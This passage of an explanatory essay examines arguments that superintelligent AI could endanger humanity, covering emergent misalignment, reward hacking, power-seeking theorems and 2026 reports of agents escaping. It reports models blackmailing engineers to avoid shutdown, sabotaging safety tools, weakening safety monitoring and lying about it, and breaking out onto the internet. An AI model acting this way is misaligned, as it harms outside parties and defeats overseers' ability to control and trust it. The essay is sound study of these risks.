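Moral views other than utilitarianism could also endanger people. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, David Pearce (2019) imagines a superintelligence that can take the point of view of every other being. He thinks it would have no more reason to favour humans than to favour Aryans, and finds it unclear why a benevolent one would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us around in our present form. A machine that fitted together the goals of all creatures, as in Petersen's argument, would have to include the goals of the animals people eat. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that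 human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though it might come about without harm to anyone. They doubt that we should call such an outcome a "risk".

Most moral views that people hold forbid killing the innocent, even for a large gain in total pleasure, and humans would be safe alongside a superintelligence that converged on one of those views. Moral convergence would therefore probably be good overall. It would make premise 1 false, so the argument from indifference would fail. But humans could still go extinct if a machine that cared about everyone decided that the world would be better without humans.

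Convergence could also be partial. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, with suggesting that we think of an AI's goal as something that may change as the AI reflects, until it settles. The orthogonality thesis allows it to settle on almost any goal, while the Moral Realism Tall Order allows only one. There might instead be a moderate number of such goals, some good for people and some terrible, with the AI drifting towards whichever is closest to the goal it started with. Designers would then have less freedom than the orthogonality thesis implies, and the outcome would depend heavily on the goals that an AI has when training ends.

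## What trained AI systems have turned out to care about

The developers of a language model choose a body of text, some examples and a few ways of marking answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of internal numbers until the marks improve. Nobody writes in a scoring function like the workshop program's *U*. The model's goals, if it has any, are a by-product of training, and developers have to discover them by watching what the model does or by examining its insides. These observations supply the evidence on premise 2, the claim that training does not reliably instil concern for people.

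### How goals arise without a programmer

In pretraining, a model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Its penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that follows. The penalty is about 0.1 if it rated that word 90 per cent likely and about 4.6 if it rated it 1 per cent likely. Each penalty slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. Over a large part of the internet, a model can keep its penalties low only by learning what influences the choice of words, such as whether the speaker is a nurse or a swindler. Researchers call a consistent character of this kind a persona. In this limited sense, Ray Kurzweil was right to predict that AI would derive from human intelligence.

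Later training favours one persona, the helpful assistant. Developers show the model sample conversations and apply the same word-by-word penalty. They also collect ratings of its answers from people or other AIs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first towards answers with high predicted ratings. Some developers also use written principles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a document called Claude's constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the company's methods, in which Claude drafts an answer, rewrites it to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and is then trained on the rewritten version. Finally, developers can reward the model for finishing tasks, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

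Ratings and rewards only approximate what developers want. A program can pass its tests without working, for instance by containing only the expected answers. Earning reward in such ways is called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a set of isolated bugs once models can reason about how their developers evaluate them.

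### What the text contributes

Science fiction and the AI safety literature are both full of machines that deceive their makers. A model that has learnt from such text might expect AIs to behave that way, and might do so itself when a prompt casts it as an AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four small models from scratch on about 550 billion word-pieces each, varying only what the text contained about AI. They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios with two options. One option was always a misdeed that would help an AI with almost any goal, such as secretly making its successor loyal to itself. These are the shares of misdeeds that the models chose before any later training:

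| Text about AI in pretraining | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Scenarios that they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45 to 9 per cent is striking because the added documents made up only about 1 per cent of the text. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models bad is weaker, because a model picking options at random would score 50 per cent.

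All four models then went through the same later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misdeed 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that later training may more easily remove behaviour that a model has already learnt to recognise.

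Anthropic came to a similar view of pretraining after studying a failure in one of its own models. In 2025, its researchers put models from several companies into fictional workplace dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for Claude 4's behavior. Its safety training might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

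They now think a gap in the model's safety training was largely responsible for the misconduct. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, so scenarios that allowed it to act were unfamiliar. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. Two other results fit this explanation. Misconduct rose when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and it fell after training on invented stories about admirable AIs, even though those stories were not specifically about blackmail.

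Human text seems to give a model an understanding of good conduct and a wide choice of characters, good and bad. Deliberate training has the most influence on which character the model adopts and in which situations. Current assistants owe much of their good behavior to this training, since Claude 4 behaved worst in situations its safety training had not covered. But the training builds on what the model learned from the text, and teaching kindness to a system that had never read about it would be much harder.

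### Narrow lessons with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model's character can easily change. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had already been through safety training, and trained it further on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 that Betley's team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. What the model learned thus depended on what the code implied about the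 person supplying it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when the researchers gave a model no examples, only a numerical reward for wrong answers. Because a single number carries very little information, they suspected the training was drawing on something already in the model.

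The researchers looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into many separate patterns (2.1 million in this case). They found which patterns had grown stronger in the misaligned models, then turned the most likely candidates up and down by hand. One pattern controlled the misconduct better than any other. Turning it up made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave. The text that activated this pattern most strongly was mostly quotations from morally questionable characters.

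Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, linked similar patterns in four openly available models to web stories about villains and domination. Training a model on those stories did not reliably corrupt it, but training it on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same material did. This may be because the model was trained to answer like a villain, though something about AI-written prose could also be responsible.

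Nadaf blocked a small set of persona-related directions in a model's internal activity throughout its training on bad examples. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to none, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour the examples demonstrated. His results come from one fairly small model. In that model, flawed code with an educational framing led to at least as many misaligned answers as flawed code without it, which is a reason for caution about the original finding.

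Emergent misalignment complicates the argument that AI is more likely to be indifferent than malicious, which relied on malice being a very specific goal. The models in these experiments behaved more like film villains than paperclip maximisers. A model trained on human fiction has already learned to portray cruel characters, and fine-tuning it on a few thousand bad examples can make it act like one.

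### Cheating that turned into something worse

Unlike deliberately bad training data, reward hacking arises in ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research studied its effects in November 2025. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat on coding exercises, then trained it with task rewards in real programming environments. As they expected, it learnt to cheat. CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad* reports that it also began to fake good behaviour, frame colleagues, cooperate with hackers and sabotage safety research, though nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study, it wrote a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. Training on human ratings repaired its behaviour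 in chat but not in programming work.

Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed worked much better. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. Strict warnings against cheating made the misconduct worse. As with the security course, the explanation seems to be that doing something permitted doesn't suggest bad character. A model that cheats against orders is learning to act like someone who breaks rules, and people who break one rule tend to break others.

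Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, repeated the experiment with an open model and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. They scored the results on ten measures, including whether the model would frame a colleague and whether it would use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. Models that learnt to cheat became more misaligned, and giving them permission to cheat prevented this. A second replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from permission. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model that had learnt to cheat on real coding problems became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but did not become malicious in general. There is now good evidence that learning to cheat can lead to other misconduct, but how far this spreads and how reliably permission prevents it seem to vary between models.

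### Preferences that nobody chose

Even a well-behaved model may have preferences that its developers did not intend. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², and looked for the values that best predicted the choices by the formula

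P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is 1 higher for the parrot than for the property right, and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84 per cent of the time. If a model chose haphazardly, no set of values would predict its choices well.

The predictions became more accurate as models grew more capable. In the largest models, less than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The models' preferences also became more alike, probably because the models had learnt from much the same text. They grew more opposed to having their values changed but, on the whole, more averse to gaining power by coercion.

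Some of the preferences were ugly: GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted this, so it is evidence that training can produce the wrong values. It is not evidence of indifference, because an indifferent system would give all those lives a value of zero, and GPT-4o's choices gave them positive but indefensibly unequal values.

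Researchers dispute whether models really have such values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, systematically varied the details of the choices and found that even the most capable models were significantly incoherent. Coherence did not rise with capability, though models were more coherent when they had time to reason. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose and found that coherence did rise with capability. The models avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Training objectives did not explain many of these preferences.

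The disagreement may be partly about what the researchers measured. Picking between two states of the world is more like answering a quiz than making a real choice, such as picking a task and then having to do it. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared the values that two models claimed to have with the values implied by the actions they chose in dilemmas. The two rankings were negatively correlated, at −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked, but first when they had to choose an action. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) kept the task the same and changed only whether success would lead to an outcome that the model ranked high or low. It reports a gap between models' measured preferences and their behaviour. It would therefore be rash to assume that GPT-4o would trade lives at ten to one if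 it had the chance.

### The dispute over alignment by default

Some researchers think the evidence from language models has largely refuted premise 2. One of them is agarriga, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* The classic argument was that heavy training on imperfect measures would make AIs value things that humans don't. Agarriga instead sees AIs that are "really nice and somewhat naive", and is fairly but not fully convinced that alignment with what users intend is already happening.

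The best evidence for this view is how well some corrective training generalises. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted temptations much like those in their tests, misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with a larger set of 85 million word-pieces. They achieved the same improvement with 3 million word-pieces of conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI in those conversations was never tempted itself, so the model had applied what it learned about advising others to its own conduct. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about good AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

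Wang and colleagues at OpenAI also found emergent misalignment easy to reverse in the one case they tried. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it misaligned, and then on 120 examples of secure code, which lowered its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, though the advice was unrelated to the original fault.

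Good behaviour may be as easy to lose as it is to restore. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents saying that dispatchers of trading ships should follow a fair-minded charter and not simply maximise profit. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of those examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The two versions endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so asking them about it would not have revealed the difference.

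Jose and Stastny found a similar split between what a model professes and how it develops. To protect a model in advance, they trained it on 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model came to defend this view even under hostile questioning. Yet once it learnt to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with runs scoring 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Anthropic's 2025 study had reported success with similar documents, according to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), so the method may depend on details that nobody yet understands.

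Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can also improve its results on that test without fixing its behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and its blackmail rate there was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Hardly anyone thinks that pretraining alone makes a model trustworthy. If developers keep fixing faults with present methods, the optimists have a decent case for faults that developers have noticed, but a weaker one for faults that nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to leave an AI with a mix of strange drives that happened to score well. The taste for easy work and the habit of avoiding unwelcome truths, both found in assistants that most people consider pleasant, look somewhat like small, harmless examples of such drives.

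### What AI agents did in 2026

Critics can object that researchers contrived laboratory tests to make models misbehave, but in 2026 misconduct also affected an outside company. That spring, several OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test began cooperating to cheat, swapping ideas on a message board they had set up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they used the board throughout May and June and eventually found a way onto the internet. Staff discovered the escape and cleaned up the system, but the agents got out again two days later. OpenAI shut them down only after they had broken into the network of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July.

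The agents also reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI said it had not disclosed this because the incident resembled ones it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Researchers later found that the agents had reached at least a dozen more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June, according to Fortune. Anthropic admitted to similar escapes.

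Both companies put much of the blame on error. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* lists minor operational mistakes that gave agents access to the internet, and difficult or impossible tasks that drove them to cheat. These mistakes explain how the agents could do harm and what pushed them towards it, but not why they went ahead. An agent might have innocently mistaken a real website for part of the exercise, but that is harder to believe of a group that kept a private message board for weeks and broke out a second time.

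Another explanation is over-persistence, in which an agent has some regard for others but pursues its task too doggedly. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. One of the agents then falsely denied what it had done, which is a reason to doubt that its behavior was benign.

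Another possibility is that the agents were indifferent to outsiders. A reward for finishing a task doesn't depend on how the work affects the owner of a wiki, so a model trained on such rewards has no reason to consider him unless another part of its training provides one.

Baines and colleagues varied how much more it cost to follow the charter than to hire the cheapest crew, a method that could help distinguish weak concern from none. Their original model kept to the charter as the extra cost rose, while the version with 164 contrary examples followed it less and less. A model with no regard for the charter would have taken the cheapest crew at any price difference. Many of the 2026 incidents involved tasks with no honest solution, so an agent that respected other people's property would have failed the task entirely. The agents' concern for outsiders was too weak to make them accept failure,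 but we can't infer that it was zero. The difference between weak concern and none matters a good deal if an AI could spare people while giving up little.

Other records also suggest that AI systems go too far in trying to complete their tasks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, leaves out tests designed to provoke misconduct but still includes more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model was willing to misbehave to complete difficult tasks, but did not believe that the model had dangerous coherent goals. The agents used other people's computers as a means of passing their tests, and none of the incidents gives much sign of an AI with a larger purpose of its own.

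### From present models to a superintelligence

AI itself may help correct such faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to prompts designed to get round a model's rules. For each failure, the agents found a method that worked without damaging the model's general abilities. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents' methods closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's initial score and a perfect one, while human researchers' methods closed 20 per cent. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they were developed on.

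This is good evidence that progress can be fast when a failure is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures because public tests for them already existed, so the agents could always check whether a remedy was working. With a superintelligence, much of the difficulty would be knowing what to measure. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI warn that as models surpass human experts, graders may no longer notice when a model cheats. Training would then reward the cheating, and the effects might spread as they did in the coding experiments.

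In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk, and because of examples missing from the public version, it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also found that the company's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. Limited capability is a good reason not to worry about a current model, but it cannot apply to a superintelligence.

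Reliance on human text could become a disadvantage too. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports Evan Hubinger's concern that this could happen if models come to see themselves differently. Today's models learn to see themselves as AI assistants, and human writing about assistants is fairly mild. If a future model came to see itself as a superhuman AI, it would draw on writing in which such machines often turn against people. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that developers could counter this by adding better stories, but the researchers tested the method only on small models answering two-option questions.

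Anthropic's 2025 study also shows that good conduct isn't always evidence of good goals. In one test, the model that had learnt to cheat was working as a customer service agent when it received a hidden message from a group of hackers, who offered to free it from its restrictions if it gave them a way into the system. The model refused, but CyberScoop reports that in its written reasoning the model weighed the chance to "remove my safety constraints" against the danger of being caught, and decided the danger was too great. A superintelligence might not be in danger of being caught.

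Researchers can sometimes get round this by examining a model's internal activity, which can reveal a fault before it shows in behaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed bad examples into good training data. When only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the villain-like pattern grew stronger while the model's answers still looked entirely normal. But the researchers already knew which fault they were looking for, and they could compare the model with a copy from just before it went wrong.

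## Why an AI with an unrelated goal would still want resources

A machine that is indifferent to human welfare is dangerous only if it has a use for something that people need. A pocket calculator, for example, is indifferent but harms nobody. According to premise 3, most open-ended goals would give an AI a use for things that people need.

In a March 2008 lecture, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot whose only goal is to play good chess would want resources. He predicted that unless its makers designed it very carefully, it would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources, much like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

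A robot whose goal is to play chess has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't play when it is off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining this to his friends. If someone changed the robot's goal to playing draughts, it would play less chess, so it also has a reason to protect its goal. More computing power would help it play better, and *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that money would help too, since the robot could buy chess books and hire tutors.

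Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thought the word misleading. Most people fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of things they care about, not because they have a drive to do it. In Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence, many intelligent agents are likely to try to stay in existence, keep the same final goals, think better, and get better technology and more resources, because these would help with a wide range of goals.

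This applies even to an agent that doesn't value its own survival. A program that can copy itself might not mind losing one copy if the others had the same goal, so Bostrom considered preserving the goal more fundamental than survival. But an agent that was short of memory might delete part of its goal if it never expected to use that part.

### A calculation that can always be more certain

Suppose an AI has to work out a single number, and its only goal is to maximise the chance that its answer is right. A single computer makes a mistake 1 time in 100. Each extra computer checks the result and, if there is a mistake, corrects it 9 times out of 10. With *n* extra computers, the chance of a right answer is

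P(*n*) = 1 − 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ.

The first extra computer raises the chance from 99 to 99.9 per cent, and the second raises it to 99.99 per cent. After ten, the chance of a mistake is one in a trillion. Each computer helps only a tenth as much as the one before, but the benefit never reaches zero. An agent that cares about nothing else has no reason to stop at ten computers or ten thousand, because whatever people might have done with those computers counts for nothing in its goal. (Real computers often share the same faults, so the benefit would shrink faster than this. The agent would then have a reason to want computers of different designs.)

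Protecting itself can help the AI as much as getting another computer. Suppose the AI has one checker, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will switch it off before it delivers the answer. Removing that danger would raise its chance of success by about 0.1 percentage points, slightly more than adding a second checker would.

If the agent lost, say, a millionth of the value of a right answer for each computer it used, it would use four checkers but not a fifth, which would add only nine ten-millionths to its chance of success. The task would be as modest as before, but the penalty would give the agent a reason to stop adding computers.

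Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a much larger version, in which an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. Turner, Smith and colleagues recall his example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019). AI helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without doing this. Minsky's story requires an agent that wants the proof above everything else and is powerful enough to take over the planet.

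### How leaving people out of a goal can hurt them

The harm to people can be written as a small optimisation problem. Let *x* be the resources that an AI uses for its goal, *h* the resources left for human welfare, and *B* the total available. The AI's success is *f*(*x*), which always rises as *x* rises. Its problem is to

maximise *f*(*x*), subject to *x* + *h* ≤ *B* and *h* ≥ *h*ₘᵢₙ,

where *h*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest value that *h* can take. Suppose the AI found a plan that left *h* above this minimum. It could move a little from *h* to *x*, and *f*(*x*) would rise, so the plan was not the best one. The best plan must therefore have *h* = *h*ₘᵢₙ. For example, if *B* is 100, *h* can fall to zero, and *f*(*x*) is the square root of *x*, then leaving people a single unit gives the AI a score of 9.95, while taking everything gives it 10. It takes the last unit for an improvement of half a per cent.

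The AI isn't hostile to people, since *h* does not appear in *f*. But the result assumes that the AI can turn what people use into something it can use, that taking it has no downside for the AI, and that people contribute nothing to *x*. If the AI needed human workers, it would leave them enough to keep working. Bostrom made the same point about an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, but its behaviour would take "a sinister turn" once it expected more digits from destroying them.

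*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, people care about certain features of the world and are better off with more of any of them, but limited resources prevent them from having unlimited amounts of everything. People give a robot a goal that mentions only some of these features. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score on that goal, and the score approaches the highest possible value.

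Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the goal ends up at its minimum. The proof is the same as the one above. If any missing feature were higher, the robot could trade some of it for more of a feature in its goal. They note that this is unsurprising and may not be bad, since the minimum might be tolerable.

The second theorem gives two conditions under which the robot will eventually push human utility down to any chosen level, *u*, or lower, whichever features its goal includes and whatever method it uses to pursue them. First, the states of the world that are both possible and at least as good as *u* must form a compact set, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*. Second, at least one feature missing from the goal must be able to fall far enough. The first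 condition tends to hold when each extra amount of a feature matters less to people than the last, or requires giving up more of the other features.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that decides which posts to show. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four scores, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores cannot add up to more than 100. The best possible total is 20, with a score of 5 on each. But well-being is hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. If no score can go below zero, the system will end up with about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the other two, a total of 14.1. In their simulation, which started from a site with high variety and well-being, utility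 first rose but eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two features the system maximised.

The early improvement would make this kind of failure hard to notice in time. The severity of the failure depends heavily on how low the missing scores can fall. Here they could fall only to zero, so a total of 14.1 is disappointing but not catastrophic. For human welfare the minimum could be death, unless something stops the robot first, and the model doesn't include anyone who could resist the robot.

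Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found two ways to avoid the problem. The first is to require the robot to leave every feature missing from its goal exactly as it was, so that any improvement by its own measure is a real improvement for people. The second is for people to keep replacing the goal, each time choosing the features that matter most at that point. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or interfere with their attempts to change its goal. Omohundro and Bostrom predict that a capable agent would interfere, so the second solution has to deal with one of the tendencies that make the problem serious.

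### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues tried to replace examples like the chess robot with a theorem. They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent in a given position could do on average across many goals. They then asked which choices are best for most goals. A small decision graph shows the main idea:

```
                +--> switched off
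                |
    START ------+
                |
                +--> still running --+--> makes paperclips
                                     |
                                     +--> makes water filters
                                     |
                                     +--> counts sand grains
```

Suppose the agent cares only about which of the four endings (switched off, paperclips, filters or sand) it reaches and stays in for good. A goal is then a score for each ending. If a goal gives "switched off" the highest score, swapping that score with the one for paperclips, filters or sand produces three other goals, each best met by staying on. So for every goal best met by being switched off, there are three best met by staying on. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, being switched off scores 1/2 on average, while the best of the other three endings scores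 3/4.

Turner and colleagues proved that, in a large class of formal environments, this kind of symmetry makes keeping options open the best choice for most goals. The symmetry exists in many environments where someone can switch the agent off. The reasoning doesn't assume the agent has human feelings about power or death.

In the theorem, "most goals" means most of the goals an agent could have, not most of those that training produces. The theorem covers only agents that always make the best choice for their goal, and Turner and colleagues left it to later work to extend the theory to systems that learn. They made no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale.

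An action that leads to more power can be the worse choice for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. The first action is best for only a third of randomly chosen goals, while the second is best for two thirds.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) lists several extensions. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency extends beyond perfect agents to a broad class of decision-makers that someone could redirect towards different goals. Krakovna and Kramár argued that when an agent has learned a goal compatible with its training, it is likely in a new situation to avoid being shut down. Their argument is mathematical and assumes that training gives the agent such a goal.

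The philosopher David Thorstad thinks these theorems prove much less than the argument for catastrophe needs. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that inferring human loss of control from power-seeking requires a strong version of the convergence thesis, which none of the thesis's leading defences establishes.

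The decision graph shows why the strength of the thesis matters. The agent has a reason to keep running, but the graph contains no people for it to take anything from. Staying on also carries no penalty and never fails. An agent that had to fight for power might lose, or give up more than the power was worth. Before we can infer that it would seize the world's resources, we need to know how much it would gain, how much it would give up by trying and how likely it would be to succeed.

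### Gallow's case for instrumental divergence

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Bostrom moves from usefulness to pursuit in a single sentence of his thesis. Some people reply that getting resources would have only small downsides for a superintelligence, but Gallow points out that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know what the downsides are without knowing the agent's desires.

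To test the thesis, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. Each complete way the world could go gets its own score, and knowing one score doesn't help us predict any other. If Sia has only one decision to make, she is equally likely to prefer either of any two options, even if one would save her life or make her rich.

Gallow does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose options whose results are more certain, options that preserve her current desires, and options that give her more choices later. The third tendency can be very strong. Suppose someone offers her ten different prizes, one a day, and each day she can either take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next. She should take the first prize only if she likes it better than all the others, so there is a 90 per cent chance that she will wait.

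Gallow shows that an AI that tends to keep its choices open will not necessarily tend to survive or gather resources. In another game, Sia can accept a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she lives, choose again. More of her possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so random desires are more likely to favour playing. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of humans would give her more choices, because other thinking beings tend to force decisions on us.

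Even a real tendency may not make an outcome likely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that the thesis has some truth in it but at best weakly supports Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is the default outcome.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers danger from the range of possible goals, but a weaker answer to Omohundro. Sia's desires are random in every detail, so she might object to using a particular computer, or like a world in which she is switched off. The calculating AI, like a paperclip maximiser, cares about one kind of result and is indifferent to everything else, including how it gets there. Extra computers are useful to such an agent whether it is calculating a sum or the digits of pi. The more a goal restricts the means an agent may use, the less we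 can infer about what resources it will take. So it matters a great deal whether training makes AI systems unwilling to use certain means, or mainly rewards them for finishing tasks.

Clark replies more directly that if a goal requires an agent to operate for some time, switching the agent off too early makes it less successful. This follows from the goal itself, so we don't need to know what most goals are like. But Clark concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The agent might get rid of people, but it might also obey them so that they have no reason to switch it off, make itself indispensable, or influence their decisions. The incentive can also disappear if the agent is unsure what its goal should be and thinks that people who intervene may be correcting a mistake.

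### Whether a machine needs a drive to dominate

Another common objection is that people who worry about power-hungry machines are imagining machines with human instincts. Turner and colleagues cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the psychologist Steven Pinker among those who have raised it. On this view, evolution gave our ancestors a desire for dominance because it helped them reproduce, but a machine has no such history and won't try to dominate anybody unless somebody builds that desire into it.

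The argument for convergence doesn't depend on instincts, though the objection is right about them. The chess robot protects itself because it can't play chess when it is off. The AI in the decision graph stays on without any desire for power. Likewise, the OpenAI agents that broke onto the internet in 2026 did so to pass a test.

Lacking an instinct for dominance would still make some difference. A machine that wants power only as a means would have no reason to seek more once it had enough for its task, whereas a person who craves dominance may want more even when it serves no further purpose. LeCun, Zador and Pinker's objection has some force for an AI with limited aims, but not for one whose goal would always be better served by more power. The objection also assumes that nobody has built the instinct in, which is less certain for a system trained on text written by humans, who have it.

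*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) takes the objection further, arguing that a chess program could never start looking for ways to take over computers, because its goal has meaning only within the set of moves its programmers defined. More computing power would only let it search those moves more thoroughly. This is true of ordinary chess programs. Omohundro's robot is a very unusual chess player because it must be able to represent its own off switch and act on the world outside the game. But companies now sell AI agents that can already act on the wider world by using computers, sending messages and buying things.

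### Goals that seem to have a limit

Giving an AI a goal it can finish, instead of an open-ended one, might not stop it from seeking more resources. Bostrom considered an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be completely sure that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it might use more resources to check repeatedly. Each check increases its certainty by less than the last, but if nothing else matters to the agent, a tiny benefit is enough to make it continue, as in the calculation example.

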